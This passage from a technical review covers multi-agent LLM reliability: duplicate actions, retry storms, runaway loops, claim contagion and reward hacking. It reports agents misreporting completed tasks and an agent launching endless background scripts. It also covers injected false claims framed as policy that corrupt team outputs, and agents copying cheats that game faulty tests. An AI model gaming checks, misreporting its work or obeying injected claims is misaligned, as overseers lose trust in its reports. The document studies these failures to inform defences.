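2. The request is merely slow, and arrives after that point. Every check up to then gives the same result as in the first case, so the agent sends the request again here too, and the action happens twice.

Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is known and short. When every slow request took 90 seconds to arrive, software that waited two minutes before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs.

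Surprisingly, frontier models duplicated only 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with about 30% of those they could check. Without a list of past actions, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. When they had a list, they trusted it, even though it did not yet show the request in transit.

### What idempotency fixes

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging a card is not. A service can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one action. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without charging the card again.

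In Li's experiment, offering keys for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because agents used a key in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so someone reading its report would not have known about the duplicate.

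The choice of key matters more when several agents share the work. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and an approximate time. If an agent stops responding and the orchestrator reassigns its payment to another, the new agent will compute a different key unless it is given the old one, and the customer may pay twice. A key based on the invoice number would avoid this.

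An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but it does not show whether the first one happened. Xu (2026) separates these two problems in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by removing one safeguard at a time from a system that runs agents' tool calls. The full system records each action in a ledger before sending it, gives it an ID that the target service uses to reject repeats, and queries the service after a crash to determine what happened.

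In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler systems repeated actions in 117 of them. Without the step that queries the service, the system still avoided repeats, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. In a team, that uncertainty affects other agents. For example, the agent that ships the goods needs confirmation that the customer has paid. Without the ledger, the system also avoided repeats, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full system recovered in all 300.

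Xu's count of 117 repeats includes some harmless ones, such as tickets that the system updated twice with the same values. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler systems repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change with a condition attached, such as closing a case only if it is open, because the second attempt failed the condition. Designers can often add such a condition even when a service does not accept keys.

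The fully protected system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as finished only if it had saved evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The trials reused 24 cases on a single machine with a target service that Xu built, so the exact rates may not hold for other systems.

### Honest agents that cannot arrange a meeting

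Even when every message arrives, capable agents may fail to finish a simple task. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule half-hour meetings for a fictional professor. Each agent could see only the calendar of the person it represented. A run succeeded if everyone agreed on the time and nobody broke an earlier commitment. One agent with all the calendars could have solved the problem.

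In one scenario, students asked a professor for individual meetings. With one student and GPT-5.4 on both sides, every run succeeded, but the runs averaged 162 messages. After making the booking, the agents kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks. With five students, the success rate fell to 60%. The professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order the requests came, and rejected later students instead of moving an earlier booking to make room for everyone.

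In the other scenario, the professor's agent had to find one time for a group of teaching assistants. The table shows success rates over ten runs for groups of three and five assistants.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-5.4 for everyone | Claude Opus 4.8 for one agent, usually the professor's |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations, each with its own context | 50%, then 30% | 0%, then 0% |
| Private conversations, one context per agent | 70%, then 50% | 100%, then 90% |
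| Group messages | 90%, then 60% | 90%, then 80% |

The zeros occurred because Claude could not combine the assistants' replies. It tended to start sensibly, by asking everybody for their availability, but when it answered one assistant, it could not see what the others had told it. Some runs ended in livelock, which violates liveness: the agents kept exchanging messages without settling on a time. In others, the professor's agent violated safety by giving different assistants different times for the same meeting.

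Putting all of an agent's conversations into one context largely solved this for Claude, but it also led some agents to send updates about one student's meeting to students who weren't involved, and those students replied anyway.

With five assistants and GPT-5.4, group messaging reduced the average number of messages from 237 to 10. The software delivered the messages to everyone in the same order but could not control when the agents wrote them, so stale generation could still occur, this time with the conversation as the shared state. In an example from Chugh and colleagues, Alice proposes Tuesday, Bob accepts and Cara asks for Wednesday. Alice is still answering Bob when Cara's request arrives, and Bob then answers Cara before reading Alice's reply. By the time Alice agrees to Wednesday, Cara has switched to Tuesday.

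Each figure in the table comes from ten runs, so small differences mean little. The agents also had no instructions on how to communicate, and better prompts might well stop the endless thanks. Chugh and colleagues doubt that training agents in a communication style will be enough, because people will bring agents with different models and settings to the same conversation. They suggest that software should prompt a model for a reply only after the group has settled whose turn it is. This would stop agents from talking over each other, but they would have to wait for their turns, and the software would have to ensure that everyone eventually gets one.

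## Feedback loops, runaway repetition and overload

The scheduling agents in the last section kept thanking each other because each message prompted another. Whether such a loop dies out depends on its gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. With a gain of *g*, *n* trips multiply a disturbance by *gⁿ*. Five trips shrink it to 3% of its original size if the gain is 0.5, and enlarge it to 7.6 times that size if the gain is 1.5. At a gain of exactly 1, it stays the same size.

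Two agents that each answer every message once have a gain of 1, so their conversation continues at a steady pace. If a third agent joins and everyone answers everyone else, each message produces two more. The gain is then 2, and a single message leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round. Loops can also involve content, as when a claim gains credibility because agents repeat it, or when a memory store takes its own output back in as input. Later sections cover these.

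### Two pricing programs

In 2011, two Amazon sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by checking the prices every day, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

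Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of roughly 27% a day. At that rate, a $135 book takes about 51 days to reach $23.7 million, bordeebook's peak price. After somebody noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23.

These were simple pricing programs, not AI models, and each rule made some sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a margin to cover buying profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. The gain depends on both rules, so nobody could have found it by checking either program alone. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but neither had one.

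### How retries keep a system overloaded

A feedback loop can also keep a system in a degraded state without growing forever. In a metastable failure, the degraded state sustains itself after the triggering event has passed. The usual example is a retry storm.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and agents send it 60. An agent gives up on a request after ten seconds and retries up to twice. Normally every request succeeds on the first attempt. Then a short surge leaves 2,000 requests in the queue. The server works through them in order, so a new request waits twenty seconds, and its sender gives up before the server reaches it. Even after the surge ends, the agents send every request three times, which makes 180 a second, and the queue grows by 80 requests every second.

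The storm lasts because the server keeps processing attempts that agents have already abandoned. If each of its 100 answers a second reached an agent that was still waiting, the server would satisfy requests faster than the 60 new ones arrived, and the backlog would shrink despite the retries. To end the storm only by turning away new requests, an operator would have to admit fewer than 33 a second, since each request leads to three attempts.

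Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If an agent tries a tool three times, the tool tries its client library three times, and the library tries the server three times, one request becomes 27 calls to the server. Designers may not know that all these layers retry. OpenAI's Python library, for instance, retries twice by default.

Agents can also retry at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that use several model providers, describes agents that all retry after the same fixed interval during an outage, so they hit the provider's rate limit together each time. Its test simulates 100 agents switching at once to a backup provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even if the agents spaced their requests perfectly, the backup provider would need almost seven minutes to accept one request from each agent.

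### A storm in a model server

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) produced a retry storm in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. The client gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, so if every attempt timed out, the load would be 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity.

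The obvious remedy is to tell the server when a client has given up on a call, so that the server stops working on it. The table shows how this and other controls performed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the twelve minutes after the surge.

| Setting | Did service recover? | What happened to the calls |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | Yes, after 8 to 9 minutes | Many calls from the surge failed |
| Retries, no control | No | None of the calls that arrived after the surge got an answer |
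| Retries, with abandoned work cancelled | No | Most calls after the surge still failed |
| Retries limited to 10% of first attempts | Yes | Many calls from the surge never got an answer |
| Each retry joined to the work already under way | Yes | Every call from the surge onward got an answer, some of them late |

Cancellation failed because each cancelled call was retried from the back of the queue. The wait was about as long as the deadline, so a retry reached the front just as its time ran out. The retries that vLLM did start typically had less than half a second left. Calls that vLLM later aborted accounted for 79–85% of the prompt tokens it processed. An operator might not have noticed, because vLLM's own counter missed a third to a half of the prompt tokens.

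Joining retries to existing work, which Zhang and Wang call coalescing, also stopped working when the server cancelled abandoned calls immediately, because the retries had nothing to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this. Designers have to test such controls together because one can stop another from working, even when both are sensible.

The main results held for three small open models on a single GPU, with artificial requests averaging 12,000 tokens. The deadline was also stricter than many real ones. For example, OpenAI's library by default times out only after 600 seconds without new data, so a reply that keeps arriving never times out.

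### The conditions for getting stuck

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures through components that would each settle down if left alone. It gives every component a potential, a number that is zero in a good state and that the component's own actions never increase. For a server with *Q* requests waiting and capacity for *s* per step, the potential is max(0, *Q* − *s*). For the program that sends retries, it is the number of unanswered requests above a threshold.

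A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each can raise the next one's potential or act without lowering it. In a retry storm, for example, the sender's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server's answers to duplicate requests don't shorten the sender's list. The definition applies only to components that can settle once their neighbours have, so it excludes combinations that could never work.

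Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure requires such a cycle. Without a cycle, at least one component has no neighbour that can disturb it, so it eventually settles. The components that depend only on it can then settle too, and this continues until the whole system is stable.

Whether a cycle causes a failure also depends on the order in which the components act. One simulated server could process 35 requests per step and received 30, with retries every four steps. A mild surge caused a temporary backlog, but a severe one made the backlog grow without limit. Serving original requests before retries can prevent this, as can making clients wait longer after each failure. Limiting the number of retries does not by itself remove the danger.

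In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) calculate where the tipping point lies. Their example server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Requests time out after nine seconds and are retried up to three times. In a simulation, a surge to 20 requests a second filled the queue, which was still full ten minutes after the surge ended.

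The server clears 90 requests in nine seconds, so waits exceed the timeout once about 90 are in the queue. The tipping point can come earlier because service times vary and some requests time out before then. Alvaro and colleagues model the system as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state, here the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. In this model, the queue tends to shrink when it is below about 65 requests and to grow when it is above that and enough retries are waiting.

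A set of states is metastable if the system moves around inside it quickly but has only a small chance of escaping. A slow escape corresponds to an eigenvalue close to zero in the matrix of transition rates. The same server without retries doesn't get stuck this way, because a queue that receives less work than the server can handle drains in a time proportional to its length.

The two accounts differ on whether a system can stay stuck forever. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable failure as a run that never settles. Alvaro and colleagues prove that their model eventually recovers with probability 1, though the expected wait can be enormous. An operator with a ten-minute deadline would count a run as a failure whether it never settles or recovers too late.

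In the simulation, cutting new requests to 8 a second let the server recover quickly. The worst-case arithmetic requires a much larger cut, but this one was presumably enough because the server drops requests that don't fit in its queue, which keeps waits close to the timeout.

### Loops in which every call succeeds

Agents can also repeat themselves while every server responds on time. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a path that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. Waiting for a run to go on forever is not a practical test, so they built a scanner that looks for missing limits in the code:

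1. It translates each project into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits.
2. It connects these into a graph. This includes links that an agent framework creates behind the scenes, such as returning a tool's result to the model.
3. It finds cycles that an agent can enter and that contain a costly call or stored data that keeps growing.
4. It discards cycles that a fixed limit fully covers. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
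5. A language model, GPT-5.5, removes further cases that look harmless.

The scanner examined 6,549 Python projects and reported 74 loops. Reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Of these, 17 came from unlimited retries, 16 from tool calls that continue as long as the model keeps issuing them, and 14 from conversations between agents with no turn limit. One confirmed loop was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model returned an empty reply, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the context, making it longer each time, and called the model again with no limit on attempts.

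The other six reports were false positives. Each flagged a real loop that had a limit the scanner did not detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The scanner also missed at least seven loops, which the reviewers found by checking places that two simpler AI-based methods had flagged.

Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but that is probably an underestimate. The scanner supports only eight frameworks, and it cannot recognise an agent that stays within its limits but achieves nothing. Reviewers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the study does not show how often these programs get stuck in runaway loops when they run.

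Many frameworks provide turn limits, but a limit may not cover the whole loop. Suppose a writing agent stops after ten turns, and a reviewing agent restarts it whenever the draft is poor. The writer gets ten new turns each time, so the pair can continue forever.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a well-known example of agents that would not stop talking. The study gave agents email, chat accounts and their own virtual machines for two weeks. When two agents seemed stuck in a conversation, their owner panicked and shut one down. It then turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages, which makes the example less dramatic.

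The researchers next tried to create a loop on purpose, in four ways:

- Asked to check for changed files until nothing changed, an agent named Ash stopped after about three minutes.
- Asked to monitor a file that its own checks would modify, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with Ash, an agent named Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin. It sorted out the confusion within about six minutes.
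- Told to answer each other's every message with a thought and a further question, Ash and Flux talked for at least nine days.

In the last test, neither the agents nor the software around them stopped a pointless loop, which used only about 60,000 tokens in nine days. The conversation isn't evidence that agents fall into such loops by themselves, because the instruction set the loop's gain to 1. The scripts may be more worrying, because Ash produced them in response to a fairly ordinary request and treated the job as finished.

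### Agents that repair infrastructure

An agent that operates servers becomes part of the feedback loops that keep them stable. Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity, and agents have instructions to restart any server that becomes slow. While one server restarts, the other nine run at 94%. If a second agent restarts another at the same time, the load on the remaining eight is 106% of their capacity. They slow down too, so the agents restart more servers.

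In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts an incident of this general kind, in which agents try to repair a problem they do not understand and make it worse, and people who join late have to fight the agents as well as the original fault.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well agents understand such problems. In this benchmark, agents must diagnose and repair faults in running cloud systems. In one metastable problem, a hotel-booking application has a connection timeout of only 50 milliseconds and allows up to 30 retries. While it is receiving 3,000 requests a second, a brief burst of processor load sets off a retry storm.

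Each metastable problem combines a bad application setting with a limit on computing resources. The agents reliably found the bad setting, which was visible in request records, but almost never found the resource limit, which produced no error messages. No agent identified how the two interacted. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the limit but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

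Agents sometimes restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the application, which cleared the accumulated retries. This repair leaves the resource limit in place, so the system may still be vulnerable to the next shock. In another run, the agent blamed a nonexistent network delay and never restarted anything.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28% of runs on 13 new kinds of problem, including metastable and hardware faults, compared with 61% on problems from older benchmarks. The 28% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 39 runs, and it rose to 49% when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

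A wrong diagnosis also led to more repair attempts. Stratus, an agent built for this work, averaged 3.8 after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Persistence often helped, since Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 still fixed 62% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. But Stratus can undo failed attempts, and an agent without that ability could leave a live system worse off after each one.

### What each remedy misses

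| Remedy | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Ends a run after a fixed number of steps | An outer loop that starts the run again |
| Retry budget | Keeps retries to a small share of new requests | The requests whose retries it refuses |
| Spending budget | Ends a run at a fixed cost | Loops that are slow and cheap |
| Backoff | Makes a client wait longer after each failure | Loops in which every call succeeds |
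| Circuit breaker | Blocks calls to a failing service for a while, then tests it with a few | Loops in which every call succeeds |
| Progress test | Stops a run that is getting no closer to its goal | Activity that only looks like progress |

A retry budget is the most direct protection against overload. If retries are limited to 10% of requests, the agents that send 60 requests a second can never send more than 66. Even if three layers each add 10%, the total is about 80, below the server's capacity of 100.

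Backoff spreads retries over time but doesn't reduce their number. If every attempt fails, 60 new requests a second with two retries each still produce 180 attempts a second in the long run. Backoff helps only if the pauses give the server time to clear its backlog. Zhang and Wang's client waited a random time of up to three seconds before each retry, and the retry storm continued. Randomness prevents agents from all retrying at the same time, and *FailureAtlas* recommends combining it with increasingly long waits and a circuit breaker that all agents share.

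Waiting before a retry doesn't help if the error is permanent. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent system, points out that retrying after an error such as a missing file uses up the budget without giving the model any new evidence. Repetition can also make success less likely, because the failed attempt stays in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which clearing the context before a retry reduces the number of attempts needed. The software should still keep a record of completed actions outside the context, or the agent may repeat one, such as a payment.

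A progress test needs a measure of how far the system is from its goal, like the potential of Farahbakhsh and colleagues. For the professor's meetings, this measure could be the number of students without a time slot. Checking for repeated text is easier but less reliable. Ash and Flux would probably have passed such a check, because they spent part of their nine days designing a new coordination protocol.

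Turn limits don't require a measure of progress, so they work as a last resort when nobody can define one. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce them at the level where the loop arises. In the writer-reviewer example, that means limiting the number of drafts as well as the turns spent on each.

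## How an error spreads from agent to agent

The gain of a loop also determines whether a false claim spreads through a team. Suppose a research agent writes that a software library supports Windows when it does not. The claim spreads if each agent that believes it convinces, on average, more than one other agent before somebody corrects it, and dies out if the average is below one. An error needs a link between agents to spread, but agents can also share an error without communicating, as when the same document misleads them all.

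### A model of one false claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an epidemic model to follow a single false claim through a network of agents. The network has a link from agent *j* to agent *i* if *j*'s output enters *i*'s context. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or relies on the claim. Quoting the claim to reject it does not count.

The model uses three quantities:

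- *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*.
- *β* is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one colleague who holds it.
- *δ* is the correction rate, the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it before the next round.

The probability for the next round is

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β sⱼ*(*t*))],

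where the product ∏ covers every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already holds the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it does not hold the claim but at least one colleague passes it on. With *β* = 0.3, an agent that reads two colleagues who both hold the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

This is a mean-field model, which means it tracks average probabilities instead of individual runs and treats the agents' states as independent.

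### The spreading threshold

When a claim first appears, every *sᵢ* is close to zero, which allows two simplifications. The factor 1 − *sᵢ* is about 1, and the expression in square brackets is about *β* times the sum of the colleagues' probabilities. The update then becomes

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*] **s**(*t*).

Here **s** is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. *A* is a matrix with a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent, and a 0 everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of *A*, written *ρ*, is the factor by which the network can keep multiplying a pattern of probabilities. The claim therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − *δ* + *βρ* per round. It spreads if this factor is above 1, which means

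*βρ* > *δ*.

If every agent reads *k* others, *ρ* equals *k*, so six agents that all read each other have *ρ* = 5. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with five others, which do not read each other. If the centre has a weight of √5 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the centre reads a total weight of 5 and each of the others reads √5. Every agent therefore reads √5 times its own weight, so *ρ* is √5, or about 2.24.

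The table compares the two networks when *β* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.9.

| Six agents | *ρ* | *βρ* | Growth per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5 | 1.5 | 1.6× | The claim spreads |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.67 | 0.77× | The claim dies out |

The claim spreads more slowly as fewer agents remain to convince. In the full model, the fully connected team settles with about 29% of agents holding the claim in any round.

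The threshold can be misleading for a pipeline, in which each agent reads only the one before it. No message returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the claim can never pass the threshold. But the claim only has to travel down the pipeline once to reach the final report. If each handover passes it on with probability 0.9, it survives four handovers about 66% of the time.

### How well the model fits

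To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in a team of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it exactly. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each network, then chose the *β* and *δ* that best matched the average.

| Network | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | Typical error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 3 percentage points |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 points |
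| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 7 points |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 points |

These errors are small, but each curve had two adjustable parameters and only four data points to fit. The spread of a meaningless codeword also shows only that agents copy text, not that they accept a claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of attacks that used false instructions, the typical error was about 17 points.

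The fitted *β* was much lower when agents read four colleagues than when they read one. A designer therefore can't assume that a *β* measured in one network will hold in another.

Correction was also far weaker than in the six-agent example. Agents had no reason to correct a codeword, but the fitted *δ* was at most 0.02 in the attack records and never above 0.10 in any of the paper's fits. If *δ* were 0.10 and *β* were still 0.3, the claim would spread even between two agents that read each other. Rearranging the network can keep a claim below the threshold only if agents correct errors much more often than these did.

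Where a claim enters a network can matter as much as the network's shape. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions, in teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. When the notice started with the first or central agent, it reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even though some teams had a reviewer. In the two star-shaped teams, the notice reached every agent when it started at the centre, but infection rates were only 10% and 16% when it started with a worker.

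In a separate test, the effect of a false claim inserted into a message also depended on its wording. The claim rarely affected the final result when it was stated plainly. When it was presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted the result in 77–100% of runs on five frameworks and 32–52% on the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph are both star-shaped, but LangGraph's rates were at least 98%, so network shape alone does not determine the outcome.

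### Blocking a claim on its way

Xie and colleagues' remedy inspects each message before delivery and leaves the network unchanged. Software splits the message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software sends it back with the evidence so that the sender can revise the message. For claims the software can neither confirm nor refute, the operator chooses one of three modes. The fast mode labels them as unverified and passes them on, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks all of them.

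The table averages results over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A result is safe if it is usable and free of the planted claim.

| Method | Safe results | Tokens per safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,700 |
| Fast mode | 88% | 21,200 |
| Balanced mode | 91% | 30,800 |
| Strict mode | 93% | 57,600 |

The fast mode gives most of the benefit with much less overhead than strict checking, but it was less reliable in some settings. On LangGraph, only 58% of its results were safe when the attacker presented the claim as company policy.

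Detecting bad claims is useful only if the system also blocks them. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking step, only 3% of results were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no defence. A different guardrail, which replaced whole messages it judged unsafe, kept the claim out of 79% of results, but only 11% of results were both free of it and usable.

The defence seems to slow a claim's spread more than stop it. On LangGraph, the fast mode reduced the fitted *β* from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted correction rate was zero, so *βρ* was still above *δ* and, by the model's criterion, the claim was still spreading. A longer run might have ended with more agents holding it. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built themselves. A company without a reliable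 record of the relevant facts should expect less protection.

### Reliability against contagion

Removing links between agents also slows the spread of a claim, but it deprives agents of useful second opinions. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a network can limit the spread and still provide those second opinions.

An agent must be linked to a minimum number of other agents to reach a given level of reliability. In one model, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for the majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

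Suppose an agent that holds a false claim exposes each neighbour to it *τ* times on average before being corrected, and an exposed neighbour adopts it with probability *q*. With *k* neighbours, each holder creates about *qτk* new holders. The error is contained only if this number stays below 1. The table gives the result for 32 agents with *τ* = 0.12.

| Chance of adoption, *q* | Links needed for reliability | Most links that contain the claim | Workable range |
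|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 31 (everyone) | 16–31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 24 | 16–24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12 | None |

If every agent needs at least 16 links, the safest network gives each agent exactly 16. A network's largest eigenvalue is never below its average number of links, so giving some agents extra links raises the minimum possible risk.

The maximum disappears if agents have a fixed communication budget. When each agent divides the same total exposure among its neighbours, adding links weakens each one, and the number of new holders no longer depends on *k*. A group chat is closer to the case without a fixed budget, because every reader gets the whole message. Private conversations under a message limit are closer to the fixed-budget case.

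Neither limit is a sharp boundary in a small team. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 runs and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With *q* = 1/3 and 16 links per agent, *qτk* was 0.64, below the threshold, but 4.6% of runs had outbreaks. With 30 links, *qτk* was 1.20, above the threshold, but only 19.6% of runs had outbreaks. By chance, a claim can die out early or spread further than the average suggests.

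They also tested six grok-4.3 agents on 36 invented questions, planting one false answer each time. As the number of links per agent rose from two to four to five, the average number of neighbours that immediately adopted the answer rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. The share of exposed neighbours that adopted it was always one third. However, the test gave every answer a reliability score, and the agents followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that adoptions rise in proportion to the number of neighbours exposed, but it gives little evidence of how readily agents believe each other.

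The reliability side of the calculation is probably the weaker one, because it assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If their errors were as correlated as those of the nine model judges described earlier, any number of neighbours would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes. The majority of three independent votes, each 65% accurate, is right only about 72% of the time, so adding links would never raise accuracy to 90%.

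### What "error amplification" measures

Designers usually choose among a few standard team structures rather than an exact number of links. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. The 260 combinations all had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

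In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents debate each other. A centralised team has an orchestrator that checks and combines the work, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
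| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

The independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. The factor of 17 for independent teams in the first column is therefore not a ratio of failure rates. Even a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times the single agent's failure rate.

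*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a general limit on a team's failure rate. If *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, the team's chance of failure is at most *np*, or *n* times one agent's. With three agents and *p* = 0.1, independent errors give a failure rate of 27.1%, which is 2.71 times the single agent's rate. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the ratio to about 1.43.

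Kim and colleagues use the tokens in execution traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and they call this estimate the amplification factor. They report the ratio of failure rates separately, as about 1.1 to 1.3. Banu treats the 17.2 as a ratio of error rates, which does not match their definition of the amplification factor.

The 17.2 figure is not evidence of contagion either, because agents in the independent teams never read each other's work and so could not pass errors to one another. Kim and colleagues attribute the high figure to the lack of any check before the program joins the outputs.

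In their regression, amplification had no significant link to performance, either directly (*p* = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (*p* = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's success rate had *p* = 0.022, but was not significant after a correction for testing many terms at once. Each structure had one amplification value for all six benchmarks. With only five distinct values, the regression could hardly separate amplification from the other differences between structures, so these results do not show that errors are harmless.

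Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, which suggests that an orchestrator catches omissions. But hybrid teams had coordination failures, such as misread messages, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. The task mattered more than either difference. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, and 50% lower on a planning game whose steps had to happen in order.

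### When cheating spreads

Behaviour can spread much as claims do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

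The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. In the first experiment, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

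Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The first example had most of the effect. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% of agents cheated after seeing no accepted cheats, 58% after one and 68% after three. If each example had an independent chance of persuading an agent, as in Xie and colleagues' model, three examples would have produced about 89%. Presumably some agents, or agents working on some problems, would not cheat however many examples they saw, so a model with a single *β* would overestimate the effect of repetition.

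Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any visible cheat supplies working code for a test that honest code cannot pass. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the code visible. It would therefore make sense to keep rejected code out of the shared record.

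Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came before a cheat was approved. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning, and 2 when there were two.

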